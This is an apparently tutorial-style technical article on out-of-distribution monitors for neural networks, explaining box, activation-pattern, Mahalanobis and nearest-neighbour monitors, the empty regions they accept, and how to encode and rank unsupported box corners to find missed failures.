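# Testing out-of-distribution monitors: how to find inputs that a monitor accepts and a neural network gets wrong

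## What does an out-of-distribution monitor do, and what counts as a missed failure?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor runs beside a trained neural network and checks each input the network receives. It accepts inputs that resemble the network's training data and rejects the rest with a warning. Engineers propose such monitors for safety-critical uses, such as the camera systems of self-driving cars, because, as *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) points out, an ordinary classifier must output one of the classes it learned for every input. For example, a network trained on traffic signs will classify a photograph of a cow as some traffic sign.

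In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) list out-of-distribution (OOD) data among the major causes of problems at run time. They include in this category novel objects, random or corrupted inputs, data that has drifted since training, and deliberate attacks. A monitor will catch some of these, but it will also accept some inputs that lie far from any training example, and the network may be confidently wrong about them. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) proposed a systematic way to look for such cases in monitors that fit boxes around the training data.

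### The network and its monitor

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, and each neuron in the layer computes one new number from that list, usually a weighted sum followed by a simple non-linear step. If the layers are $g^1, \dots, g^L$, then an input $x$ produces at layer $l$ the values

$$f^l(x) = g^l(\dots g^2(g^1(x))).$$

This list of values is the feature vector of $x$ at layer $l$. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) monitored a 40-neuron layer of a handwritten-digit classifier, so each image becomes a point in a 40-dimensional feature space. One further layer turns these values into ten scores, one per digit. Monitors usually read a layer close to the output, on the assumption that inputs of the same class produce similar values there and inputs of different classes produce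 different ones. The layers after the monitored layer, called the upper layers, receive only the feature vector as input.

A function called softmax converts the final scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_i$, and that largest value is its confidence. Although these values look like probabilities, predictions made with confidence 0.95 may not be right 95% of the time. A prediction is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its real chance of being right.

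Most monitors compute a score for how unlike the training data an input appears, and reject the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Developers typically set the threshold so that the monitor accepts a high share of familiar inputs, often 95%. The monitor's accepted region, written $R$ below, is the set of all feature vectors it accepts.

### Four outcomes

The network's prediction is either right or wrong, and the monitor either accepts or rejects the input, which makes four cases. The table shows counts for 10,000 images, calculated from the rates that Cheng and colleagues reported for their digit classifier.

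| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | correct output: 9,840 | false alarm: 41 |
| Prediction wrong | missed failure: 100 | caught failure: 19 |

The monitor stored which of the 40 neurons were active for each correctly classified training image. It rejected a new image if its pattern differed from every stored pattern of the predicted class in more than two positions. The network mislabelled 119 images, or 1.19%. The monitor rejected 0.6% of the images, and just under a third of those were real mistakes, so it caught 19 of the 119. A stricter version that required an exact match would have caught about 82, but it would also have raised about 680 false alarms.

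A missed failure is an input that the monitor accepts and the network mispredicts. Henzinger and colleagues call it a false negative. That name causes confusion because much of the OOD literature treats familiar inputs as the positives, so an unfamiliar input that the monitor accepts is a false positive. The definition used here depends on whether the prediction is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) recommends this standard for judging monitors. Under it, an unfamiliar image that the network labels correctly is not a failure. An image that belongs to none of the classes, such as a shoe shown to a digit classifier, has no correct label, so it is a missed failure whenever the monitor accepts it.

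### The search problem

Write $\hat y(x)$ for the class the network predicts and $y(x)$ for the true one. A tester who wants to expose the weaknesses of a monitored network has to solve the following problem:

$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } f^l(x) \in R \ \text{ and } \ \hat y(x) \neq y(x).$$

The condition on the left often takes little compute to check. For a box, each neuron's value is compared with a lower bound and an upper bound. The condition on the right is harder to check because it contains the true label.

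At run time nobody supplies that label. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) contrasts this with ordinary software monitoring, where a monitor can often read the system's state and check it against a specification. A perception system has no independent record of whether a pedestrian is in the road, so its monitors must rely on indirect evidence: a second sensor, physical laws, consistency between video frames or, for OOD monitors, what happens inside the network. Before deployment, a person can look at a candidate image and label it, but people label slowly, so the search has to produce candidates worth labeling.

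Many points could be missed failures, because a monitor has to generalise from a finite set of training vectors to infinitely many points, or it would reject nearly everything new. Suppose a monitor draws a single box around the feature vectors of 60,000 training digits in 40 dimensions. Splitting each neuron's range in half divides the box into $2^{40}$ cells, about a trillion, and the training images can occupy at most one cell in 18 million. Ordinary test images cover little of the rest of the box, because they come from the same source as the training images and tend to land near them.

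### Why confidence alone is a weak monitor

The simplest monitor rejects an input when the network's confidence is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this monitor as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They measured how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For a digit classifier, the AUROC was 0.97, where 0.5 is chance.

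But confidence can be lower for bad inputs and still be very high. In the same experiments, the network's average confidence was 86% on the digits it labelled wrongly and 91% on random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns modest differences between scores into near-certainty. If there are only two classes and one scores 5 points higher, its probability is $e^5 \approx 148$ times the other's, or 99.3%.

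In the 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. Any digit is a wrong answer for a shirt, yet about 4,000 of the pictures received a probability between 0.95 and 1. A monitor that accepted everything above 0.95 would have let all of those through, and each would count as a missed failure. Dividing the scores by 3 before applying softmax, and then rejecting anything below 0.6, filtered out much of the clothing without hurting performance on digits. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that clothing alone is not a principled sample of unfamiliar inputs, and the 40% figure should not be read as a general rate.

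Broader measurements show a similar pattern, though. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, monitors using confidence or closely related scores accepted on average more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

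### Families of monitor and the regions they accept

Other monitors use the feature vector instead of the final output. The shape of the region each one accepts matters to a tester because it determines where that region can contain unexamined space.

The softmax threshold accepts an unbounded region. When only one linear layer follows the feature vector, this region contains points very far from the boundaries between classes. These points can also be far from all the training data.

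Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure the distance from a feature vector $v$ to the mean $\mu_c$ of each class, scaled by how widely the training vectors spread in each direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance, and the monitor accepts $v$ if

$$\min_c\,(v-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_c) \le \tau.$$

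Because all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the accepted region is a set of ellipsoids of identical shape and orientation, one centred on each class mean. This region fits the data well if the feature vectors in each class are normally distributed with about the same spread. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a standard statistical test on the feature vectors of their own network and found that the classes were not normally distributed.

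Their alternative keeps the training vectors themselves. It scales every feature vector to length one and accepts a new input if its $k$-th nearest training vector lies within a set distance. The accepted region is therefore made up of overlapping neighbourhoods that follow the data closely. Scaling discards length, so the monitor treats a feature vector ten times as long as a familiar one, but pointing in the same direction, exactly as it treats the familiar one.

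The activation patterns stored in the 2018 digit experiment define a cruder region. Each pattern records only which neurons are above zero, so the monitor accepts every feature vector with the same neurons above zero, however large their values. The region is the union of these sets of vectors and, like the softmax region, is unbounded.

Box monitors record a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, usually for several clusters of training data, and accept any input whose neuron values fall inside one of the resulting bounded, axis-aligned hyperrectangles. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) places boxes midway between the Mahalanobis approach, which is compact but rigid, and the nearest-neighbour approach, which adapts to the data but requires storing reference vectors.

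None of these types of monitor comes close to eliminating the problem. Sun and colleagues compared three of them on one classifier of small photographs, setting each to accept 95% of familiar images. Averaged over five collections of unfamiliar images, the softmax threshold accepted 58%, the Mahalanobis monitor 38% and their own nearest-neighbour monitor 29%. Results varied widely between collections. The Mahalanobis monitor accepted 6% of one and 84% of another, so a good result on one kind of unfamiliar input is weak evidence that a monitor will do well on another.

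### Where missed failures come from

If a missed failure has no training images near it in feature space, it lies in an empty part of the accepted region. If there are training images nearby, the tester should then check the input itself, which may be quite unlike those images or may be an ordinary example that the network got wrong. These three cases have different causes and need different repairs.

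The 2022 search method targets empty space inside the monitor's boundary. Cheng and colleagues observe that this boundary can enclose areas far from all training data, where the network's upper layers must extrapolate. Training has done little to determine their outputs there, and the monitor will raise no warning. The shape of the enclosed region is at least partly at fault, and a tighter region would exclude some of these areas.

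A tighter region does not help with unfamiliar inputs whose feature vectors match those of familiar ones. If a dog and a cat produce the same feature vector, any monitor that reads only that layer must accept both or reject both, and the upper layers must give them the same label. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) calls this feature collapse. The paper studies networks that feed their features into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that should grow more uncertain away from its data. One such system did no better than chance at distinguishing everyday photographs from pictures of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.498. The AUROC rose to 0.959 with a network constrained to roughly preserve distances between inputs, but that network also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not account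 for all of the improvement.

Ordinary classifiers can run into the same difficulty because training rewards them only for telling their own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn any feature that distinguishes a dog from a cat, and its feature vectors for the two overlapped heavily. A Mahalanobis monitor on that network had an AUROC of 0.537.

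The remaining missed failures are ordinary errors on familiar inputs. The 100 missed failures in the table above are of this kind, since the images came from the same collection as the training digits. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that some of these errors occur in the training set itself, because classifiers rarely fit their training data perfectly. The digit network in the 2022 study classified 99.34% of its 60,000 training images correctly and got about 400 wrong. Cheng and colleagues define their monitor so that every training image falls inside a box, so it accepts all of them. Henzinger and colleagues instead leave out misclassified images when they build their boxes, and their experiments suggested that this reduces missed failures.

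## How does a box monitor decide what to accept, and why does it accept empty space?

A box monitor bounds each neuron by the smallest and largest values that the neuron took over a group of training inputs. According to the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, two papers introduced this idea independently at around the same time. One used a single box around all the training data, with a small margin on each side, because proving safety properties of the upper layers required a bounded region. The other, by Henzinger and colleagues, aimed to detect unfamiliar inputs and gave each class several boxes. The later monitors described below extend this second construction.

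### Building the boxes

The construction starts with a trained network and its labelled training set $D$. For each class $c$, the developer runs the training inputs through the network again and collects the feature vectors of those that the network classifies correctly:

$$W_c = \{\, f^l(x) : (x,c)\in D,\ \hat y(x)=c \,\}.$$

A clustering algorithm then splits $W_c$ into groups of similar vectors. Henzinger and colleagues used k-means, which looks for $k$ centres that minimise the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre. Since k-means needs $k$ in advance, they increased $k$ step by step and stopped when another cluster reduced the total by less than a chosen fraction $\tau$. A lower $\tau$ gives more clusters and therefore smaller boxes.

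The box for a cluster $C$ is the smallest axis-aligned box that contains every vector in it. In a layer with $d$ neurons,

$$B_C = [a_1,b_1]\times\dots\times[a_d,b_d], \qquad a_i=\min_{v\in C} v_i, \quad b_i=\max_{v\in C} v_i.$$

At run time the monitor checks only the boxes of the class that the network predicts. If $\mathcal{C}_c$ is the set of clusters for class $c$, then

$$\text{accept } x \iff f^l(x)\in B_C \text{ for some } C\in\mathcal{C}_{\hat y(x)}.$$

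Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of two neurons and one cluster per class. The first class has the box $[0.30, 0.52]\times[0.45, 0.51]$ and the second has $[0, 0.04]\times[0.27, 0.39]$. If an input's feature vector is $(0.40, 0.50)$, which lies in the first box only, the monitor accepts the input when the network predicts the first class and rejects it when the network predicts the second.

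A box monitor takes little compute to build and run. Building a box around $m$ vectors of dimension $d$ takes time proportional to $dm$, and checking a vector against a box takes time proportional to $d$. A box for 40 neurons is stored as 80 numbers, regardless of how many training images were used to build it. It can be expanded to cover new data without revisiting the old data. Clustering is the slow step. For 60,000 handwritten digits and four monitored layers, clustering took 159 seconds on a laptop, while building the boxes took 8 seconds and checking 10,000 test images took 2 seconds.

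### A guarantee on one side only

Every vector in a cluster lies between the cluster's minimum and maximum on each neuron, so the monitor never rejects an input that helped to build it. Henzinger and colleagues also guarantee that the monitor never raises a false alarm once its boxes have "converged", meaning that no further correctly classified input from the known classes would enlarge them. But no finite dataset can show that the boxes have converged. In practice, a false alarm is a sign that the monitor needs more data or larger boxes.

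A vector outside a box has at least one neuron value outside the range seen in that cluster. Acceptance gives no matching guarantee, because a vector can have every neuron value within range and still be a combination that no training input produced. The box cannot distinguish such a combination from one that occurred in training, since it stores only the bounds and not the vectors.

Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest running another kind of detector in parallel. They tried combining boxes with a softmax threshold but found no combination that was clearly better. They suspect this is because the softmax threshold is itself a special case of a box monitor, with one box per class at the output layer. Each box restricts its own class's probability to $[\alpha,1]$ and does not limit the other classes' probabilities.

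### Activation patterns, the earlier approach

The 2018 monitor of Cheng and colleagues has nearly the opposite weakness. It records which neurons were active together but not how active they were. For three neurons, the pattern 001 means that only the third was above zero. The monitor stores all the patterns for a class in a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact graph that can hold a large set of fixed-length bit strings. Looking up a new pattern takes, at worst, time proportional to the number of neurons.

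A set of exact patterns rejects too much, so Cheng and colleagues enlarged it using Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two bit strings differ. The BDD can do this for the whole set at once by ignoring one position at a time. Starting from 001, this yields the patterns –01, 0–1 and 00–, where the dash stands for either value. Together they match 001 and every string that differs from it in one position. Repeating the operation extends the distance to two, then three.

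To decide when to stop, they used labelled validation images to measure how many of the rejected images the network had misclassified. On a monitor for stop signs, exact matching rejected 33% of images, and the network had misclassified only a tenth of those. With a distance of three, the monitor rejected 4.6%, and just over half were misclassified. The monitor used only a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons, chosen by how strongly each affected the network's score for a stop sign. BDDs become impractical beyond about 200 bits. Later work described in the tutorial avoids that limit by storing the patterns as plain arrays and comparing them in parallel on graphics processors.

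A pattern monitor can reject a combination of active neurons that never occurred in training, as long as it differs enough from the stored ones. A box monitor accepts any such combination if each neuron's value is within its range but, unlike a pattern monitor, it can reject a value that is far too large.

### The 2019 experiment

Henzinger and colleagues compared the two approaches on four image collections: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The first three have 10 classes each and the last has 43. To produce unfamiliar inputs, they trained a network on only the first $k$ of the $n$ classes and tested it on images from all $n$. For example, a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 mislabelled every image of the digits 5 to 9. They varied $k$ from 2 upwards.

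Softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 did poorly when the network was trained on few classes. Raising the thresholds to account for the number of classes, for example from 0.9 to 0.95 for two classes, did not solve the problem. A network trained on three kinds of clothing tended to assign a probability near 1 to one of its classes when given a fourth kind, just as it did for the three familiar kinds.

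On the digits, the activation-pattern monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to run for a single layer. The box monitor took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to run for four layers. The 8 seconds leave out clustering, so the advantage of boxes was in running the monitor, not in building it. The computer ran out of memory while building the pattern monitor for an 84-neuron layer.

Henzinger and colleagues also added test images of the known classes to the boxes, to simulate convergence. This removed the false alarms, as the second guarantee implies, and often barely affected the detection of unfamiliar images. A developer cannot add images that have yet to arrive, but the result suggests that many false alarms came from a shortage of data. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, and the boxes fitted them too tightly, so Henzinger and colleagues used fewer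 clusters and enlarged each box by 10%.

Monitoring several layers, and accepting an input only if it passed the check at every layer, produced more warnings, most of them correct. The benefit was largest when the network had been trained on few classes. When it had been trained on many digits, monitoring one layer was nearly enough.

They also tried balls and octagons. A ball has the same radius in every direction, but neurons have very different ranges, so balls were too coarse to be useful. An octagon adds limits on the sum and difference of each pair of neurons, which cuts off some of a box's empty corners. For 40 neurons, this requires 3,200 bounds instead of 80. Boxes in four layers detected more unfamiliar digits than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds compared with 121. The comparison favours boxes because they used more layers, but it shows that adding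 layers can improve precision with less computation than using a more complicated shape.

### Where the empty space comes from

How much of a box is empty depends on how the training vectors are arranged inside it. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, proposed a way to measure this. Their example has five feature vectors in two dimensions:

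$$(0.1,1.0),\ (0.2,0.8),\ (0.1,0.5),\ (1.0,0.3),\ (0.6,0.2).$$

The smallest box around all five training vectors is $[0.1,1.0]\times[0.2,1.0]$. Wu and colleagues divide each side into as many equal intervals as there are vectors, which gives $5\times5=25$ cells. They then split the vectors into two clusters. Cluster A contains the first three vectors and has the box $[0.1,0.2]\times[0.5,1.0]$. Cluster B contains the other two and has the box $[0.6,1.0]\times[0.2,0.3]$. In the grid below, a letter marks a cell that a cluster's box touches and a dot marks a training vector.

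| Second neuron ↓ / first neuron → | 0.10–0.28 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.46–0.64 | 0.64–0.82 | 0.82–1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84–1.00 | A • | | | | |
| 0.68–0.84 | A • | | | | |
| 0.52–0.68 | A | | | | |
| 0.36–0.52 | A • | | | | |
| 0.20–0.36 | | | B • | B | B • |

Box A touches four cells and box B touches three. The clustering coverage is the share of cells that the smaller boxes touch:

$$\frac{4+3}{25}=0.28.$$

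A monitor with one box accepts all 25 cells, although 20 of them contain no training vector. The top right of the grid is the clearest example, because each neuron reaches a high value somewhere in the training data but they are never high together. Splitting the data into two clusters, with a box for each, removes 18 cells entirely. Of the seven cells the boxes still touch, only two contain no training vector. The figure of 0.28 overstates the area still accepted, because it counts a whole cell if a box touches any part of it. By area, the two small boxes fill 12.5% of the large one.

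A real layer has too many cells to count. A class with 6,000 vectors and 40 neurons would have $6000^{40}$ cells. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the coverage of each small box from its bounds and add the results to get an upper limit on the total coverage. Subtracting the overlap between each pair of boxes from this sum gives a lower limit. In their tests on digits, the two limits differed by less than 0.1%.

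Clustering can remove the gaps between groups of vectors, but each cluster still gets a box, and a box fits most groups badly in high dimensions. If the vectors in a cluster filled a ball that touched every side of its box, the ball would cover 79% of the box in two dimensions but only about $3\times10^{-21}$ of it in 40 dimensions. Nearly all the empty space would lie towards the corners. Real clusters are not perfect balls, and if two neurons usually rise and fall together, the vectors lie along a diagonal and leave even more of the box empty.

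The choice of clustering algorithm affects how much empty space remains. Yahiaoui and colleagues compared k-means with complete linkage, which repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest distance between their farthest members. Complete linkage discourages long, thin clusters, which need large boxes. In their tests, it detected unfamiliar images better than k-means.

### A third verdict

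Henzinger and colleagues built boxes only from correctly classified inputs. Wu and colleagues build a second set for each class from the training inputs that the network wrongly assigned to it. A new vector can then fall into either set, both or neither:

- If it lies only in a box for correct predictions, the monitor accepts it.
- If it lies in boxes of both kinds, the verdict is "uncertain".
- Otherwise, the monitor rejects it.

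In another small example from Wu and colleagues, the network assigns six training inputs to class 1. Four are classified correctly, with feature vectors near $(0.08,0.06)$, $(0.22,0.16)$, $(0.69,0.61)$ and $(0.79,0.71)$. Two are wrong, with vectors near $(0.29,0.28)$ and $(0.39,0.38)$. A single box around the four correct vectors also contains both wrong ones, since they lie in the gap between the two correct pairs. An ordinary box monitor would accept another input that landed there, but a monitor with the third verdict flags it as uncertain. If the developer splits the correct vectors into two clusters, their boxes no longer contain the wrong vectors, and the monitor rejects the input.

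Many uncertain verdicts can mean that the boxes are too large, or that the network mixes right and wrong predictions in the same region and needs to be improved. Shrinking the boxes helps to distinguish these explanations, but only up to a point. If every cluster contains a single vector, the boxes no longer overlap, but the monitor would reject almost every new input.

The uncertain verdict also depends on the network making mistakes on its training data. A region that contains no training predictions, right or wrong, gets this verdict only if a correct box and an incorrect box both cover it. Well-trained networks make few such mistakes, so much of the empty space inside the correct boxes is likely to remain accepted.

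### The price of tight boxes

Wu and colleagues tested 480 monitors on a digit classifier, covering ten classes, four layers and 12 values of $\tau$. The test inputs were 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. At most settings, the monitors rejected very few digits but accepted many pictures of clothing. Lowering $\tau$ considerably reduced the number of clothing pictures accepted, and in most cases the number of accepted digits started to fall only when $\tau$ dropped below 0.1. For some classes, such as 3 and 5, changing $\tau$ had almost no effect, so Wu and colleagues recommend tuning it separately for each class. The best layer to monitor was the output layer for the digit classifier, but usually the fourth from last for a clothing classifier.

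Splitting the data into more clusters makes the boxes smaller, but the monitor may then reject more ordinary inputs. Suppose a cluster has $m$ vectors and a new vector comes from the same source. On any one neuron, each of the $m+1$ values is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest, so the new one falls outside the recorded range with probability at most $2/(m+1)$. With 40 neurons and a single cluster of 6,000 vectors, the chance of leaving the box on any neuron is at most $80/6001$, or 1.3%. If the developer splits the same data into 60 clusters of 100, a typical new vector may fall outside its own cluster's range on up to $80/101\approx0.8$ neurons on average. Many ordinary inputs would then trigger a warning, unless they fell into another box of the same class.

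Developers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms. On the digits with five known classes, Henzinger and colleagues found that enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 was enough to remove all false alarms. The monitor can also tolerate a fixed number of violated ranges before raising a warning, as the tutorial describes. Both options enlarge the accepted region, and the added space may contain no training vectors either.

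This trade-off makes it hard to compare monitors. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) used *Monitizer*, a software tool for tuning and testing monitors, to optimise four of them to detect everyday photographs given to a digit classifier while accepting at least 70% of digits. The monitor that models neuron values with a normal distribution detected the most photographs but accepted only about 70% of digits. The other three, including a box monitor, accepted more digits. Azeem and colleagues left the box monitor out of their wider comparison by AUROC because that measure requires a single threshold that the tester can vary, which the original box monitor lacks.

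### Grading how far an input falls outside

Yahiaoui and colleagues addressed this in March 2026 with Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring. In place of a yes-or-no check, their monitor counts how many bounds an input violates. If $\phi_i(x)$ is the $i$-th monitored value and cluster $C$ has the range $[a_i^C,b_i^C]$ for it, the score for class $c$ is

$$s(x,c)=\min_{C\in\mathcal{C}_c}\ \#\{\,i:\phi_i(x)\notin[a_i^C,b_i^C]\,\}.$$

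The minimum comes from the box that fits the input best. A second version of the score adds up how far the values fall outside their bounds. The developer can choose a threshold for either score, such as one at which the monitor accepts 95% of familiar images.

Henzinger and colleagues had already monitored several layers, but with a separate set of boxes for each. Yahiaoui and colleagues combine the layers in one box and include convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image. Recording every value in such a layer would produce a huge vector that changes whenever an object moves, so they record only each filter's lowest value, highest value and the fraction of positions where it is active. They also include the layer just before the output, and they scale everything except the fractions to a common length.

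Clustering works poorly on vectors this long, so the method clusters the images using only the active fractions, then builds the boxes from all the monitored values. The number of clusters in each class is the square root of its number of training images, so CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class, gets about 70 clusters of about 70 images in each class. By the calculation above, an ordinary new image could fall outside nearly 3% of its cluster's ranges. With hundreds of monitored values, a monitor that rejected an image for a single value out of range would reject most familiar images, so the monitor has to count how many values are out of range.

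A further version, called aggregated scoring, allows for doubt about the predicted class. It weights each class's score by the probability that the network gives that class:

$$S(x)=\sum_c p_c(x)\,s(x,c).$$

The table shows AUROC in percent on OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests for OOD detectors. "Far" inputs are very different from the training data, such as digits or textures shown to a classifier of everyday objects. "Near" inputs are similar pictures of classes the network did not learn. SCALE, a strong recent competitor, adjusts the network's internal activations before scoring the output.

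| Detector | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-100 far | CIFAR-100 near | ImageNet-1K far | ImageNet-1K near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.8 | 80.3 | 85.2 | 76.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.7 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 58.7 | 74.3 | 55.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.0 | 90.6 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 90.2 | 71.1 |
| SCALE | 86.4 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 96.5 | 81.4 |
| Boxes, violation count | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 | 91.8 | 75.5 |
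| Boxes, aggregated count | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.7 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 78.6 |

The boxes do best on far inputs, where they lead on both CIFAR collections and come second to SCALE on ImageNet. They are much weaker on near inputs, where even the aggregated count scores slightly below plain softmax confidence for CIFAR-100. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the aggregated count accepts 58% of near inputs on CIFAR-100 and 66% on ImageNet. Results were better on two transformer networks, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The aggregated count scored 82.3% and 83.0% on near inputs for these networks, compared with 80.1% and 79.0% for the best competing detector on each.

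On CIFAR-100, using four earlier convolutional layers as well as the layer before the output, instead of that layer alone, raised the AUROC on far inputs from 83.5% to 89.9% but lowered it on near inputs from 79.6% to 76.2%. Early layers mostly respond to edges, colours and textures, which separate a photograph from a digit but not one animal from another.

These scores do little to exclude the empty space inside the boxes. Every vector inside a box of the predicted class has a violation count of zero, whether it lies among the training vectors or in a corner far from them. A monitor with a threshold above zero accepts all of these vectors, along with some outside the boxes. Aggregation can help when the network is unsure. Suppose an input lies inside a box of its predicted class but violates 50 bounds for the only other plausible class. If the network gives the two classes probabilities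 of 0.6 and 0.4, the score is $0.4\times50=20$. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the score is only 0.5. The aggregated score therefore helps less when the network is confident in a wrong answer.

### Boxes for a fine-tuned language model

Box monitors are also used beyond image classification. *BAM* (2024) uses them with networks that locate objects in images, without retraining the networks or changing their architecture. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) applies them to large language models fine-tuned for a particular subject. A model fine-tuned on medical questions, for example, may still answer a question about tax law fluently, and the monitor should reject that question.

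LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It leaves an original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to the layer's output:

$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

*LoRA-BAM* takes feature vectors from this added layer, the part of the model that fine-tuning changed. It collects the vectors for the fine-tuning questions, clusters them and puts a box around each cluster. There are no predicted classes, so the monitor accepts a question if its vector falls inside any box.

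A question can be worded in many ways, and a box that fits the original wordings too tightly would reject some of the others. *LoRA-BAM* therefore enlarges each box according to the standard deviation of each feature within the cluster, so features that vary more get more room. It also adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that encourages the model to give paraphrases of a question similar feature vectors. If this works, the boxes need less enlargement to accept a reworded question.

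Enlarging a box can add a lot of empty space. If a cluster's values span four standard deviations on each feature and the developer adds half a standard deviation at both ends, every side of the box becomes 1.25 times as long. With 40 features, the volume grows by a factor of about 7,500, and the added space contains no vectors from the cluster. The experiments compared monitors with and without the paraphrase term, but they used few random seeds and a model with only half a billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how well the method would work on the much larger models now in common use.

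## How can the empty corners of the accepted region be found and ranked?

In the 2022 paper, Cheng and colleagues look for empty parts of the box in which to test the network. They search the corners, where every monitored neuron is close to the smallest or largest value it took in training. They write each training vector's position as a string of bits, calculate which corners contain no training vector, and discard the empty corners that have a training vector nearby.

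### Which corners are empty

The monitor in the paper is slightly simpler than the class-by-class version described above. It has $k$ boxes, which together contain every training vector, and it rejects an input if the feature vector lies in none of them. Each neuron $j$ also has a margin $\delta_j$. For a box with bounds $[a_j,b_j]$, a corner is a smaller box that restricts every neuron to one of its two margins:

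$$c = I_1\times\dots\times I_d, \qquad I_j=[a_j,\,a_j+\delta_j]\ \text{ or }\ I_j=[b_j-\delta_j,\,b_j].$$

A box has $2^d$ corners because there are two choices for each of $d$ neurons, so $k$ boxes have $k\cdot 2^d$ corners. A corner is supported if at least one training vector lies in it, and unsupported otherwise.

Cheng and colleagues also require the boxes to fit tightly. For every neuron, at least one training vector must have a value in the lower margin and at least one in the upper margin. In an unsupported corner, each neuron's value is therefore familiar from training, and only the combination is new.

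One of the paper's examples has a layer of two neurons, a margin of 0.15 and a box $[0,1]\times[2,3]$ containing five training vectors:

| Training vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Second neuron | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The vector $(0.1,2.9)$ supports the corner where the first neuron is low and the second is high, and $(0.9,2.1)$ supports the high–low corner. The other two corners are empty. The vector $(0.8,2.8)$ misses the high–high corner by 0.05 on each neuron, while no vector comes within 0.47 of the low–low corner. A tester with limited time should start with the low–low corner, because the network has to extrapolate further there.

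### Turning positions into bits

The method gives each neuron $\phi$ bits, where $\phi$ is at least 2. A value in the lower margin gets $\phi$ zeros and a value in the upper margin gets $\phi$ ones. The range between the margins splits into $\phi-1$ intervals of equal width,

$$w_j=\frac{b_j-a_j-2\delta_j}{\phi-1},$$

and a value in the $\tau$-th interval gets $\phi-\tau$ zeros followed by $\tau$ ones. With 3 bits, the codes are:

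| Position of the value | Code | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Lower margin | 000 | 0 |
| Lower half of the middle range | 001 | 1 |
| Upper half of the middle range | 011 | 2 |
| Upper margin | 111 | 3 |

Joining the codes of all the neurons gives one string for the whole feature vector. A layer of 40 neurons with 3 bits each produces 120-bit strings.

This is a unary code, in which the number of ones gives the level. If two values have levels $s<t$, their codes differ in exactly $t-s$ positions, where the higher value has a one and the lower value has a zero. Adding this up over the neurons, the Hamming distance between two vectors with levels $s_1,\dots,s_d$ and $t_1,\dots,t_d$ is

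$$H=\sum_{j=1}^{d}|s_j-t_j|.$$

Hamming distance therefore counts steps on a grid. A distance of 3 can mean that one neuron is three steps away or that three neurons are each one step away.

In an ordinary binary code, the Hamming distance between two codes does not always match the number of intervals between them. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) gives each neuron two bits, with the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 for four successive intervals. The neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are two intervals apart, differ in only one. Cheng and colleagues warn in their 2023 tutorial that Hamming distance loses its physical meaning when a neuron has several bits. This is true of the binary code but not of the unary one. The drawback of the unary code is its length, since $\phi$ bits distinguish only $\phi+1$ levels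 instead of $2^\phi$.

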